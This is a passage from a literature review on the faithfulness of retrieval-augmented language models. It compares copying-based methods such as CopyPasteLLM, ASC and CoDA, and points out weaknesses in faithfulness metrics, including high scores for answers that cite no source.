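Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. Long and colleagues ask the model to preserve the exact wording of the context, while Pham and colleagues ask for an answer "in your own words". Copying follows the first instruction and breaks the second, so it is a copy-paste shortcut only in Pham and colleagues' task. A quotation may be the better answer for a reader checking a contract, but it may be of little use to someone who wants an explanation, as the low usefulness ratings for the search engine that copied most suggested.

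Long and colleagues disagree more directly with Pham and colleagues about what copying shows. Long's group suggests that copying reduces errors by "fostering genuine contextual belief", and uses it as a practical measure of faithfulness. Pham's group holds that a copied sentence is only as reliable as its source and does not show whether the model can stay within the evidence on its own.

The evidence favours Pham and colleagues on using copying as a measure. ASC reduced copying, yet the share of all sentences, including copied ones, that a checker found unsupported fell in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. A model can therefore make fewer unsupported claims without copying more. The selector that Ladhak and colleagues built for summaries supports the same conclusion.

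But their argument doesn't refute CopyPasteLLM's main result. Its gains on FaithEval came from one-letter answers, so quoting can't explain them. Training on copied text with the right conclusion attached evidently made the model rely more on its context, even when it wasn't quoting. Neither group has tested the other's model. Measuring the error rate of the sentences CopyPasteLLM writes in its own words would show whether those also became more reliable. Meanwhile, *CoDA* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) encourages copying by adjusting a model's attention.

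Neither approach checks whether a model has applied the source correctly. *GRACE* (2026) explicitly defines faithfulness to include valid deductions, such as applying a rule stated in the context, but checking one sentence at a time can't show whether the model applied the right rule. ASC could give a nearly full score to "You can get all your money back on returned items for up to 30 days", even though the customer with the sale item is entitled only to store credit.

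Some faithfulness scores can be high even when the model has no source. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) compared five ways of finding passages for medical questions and added a condition with no passages. Answers in that condition had the highest faithfulness, 0.978, compared with about 0.90 for the others, because there was nothing for them to contradict. Their relevance to the question was 0.287, less than half that of the answers with sources.
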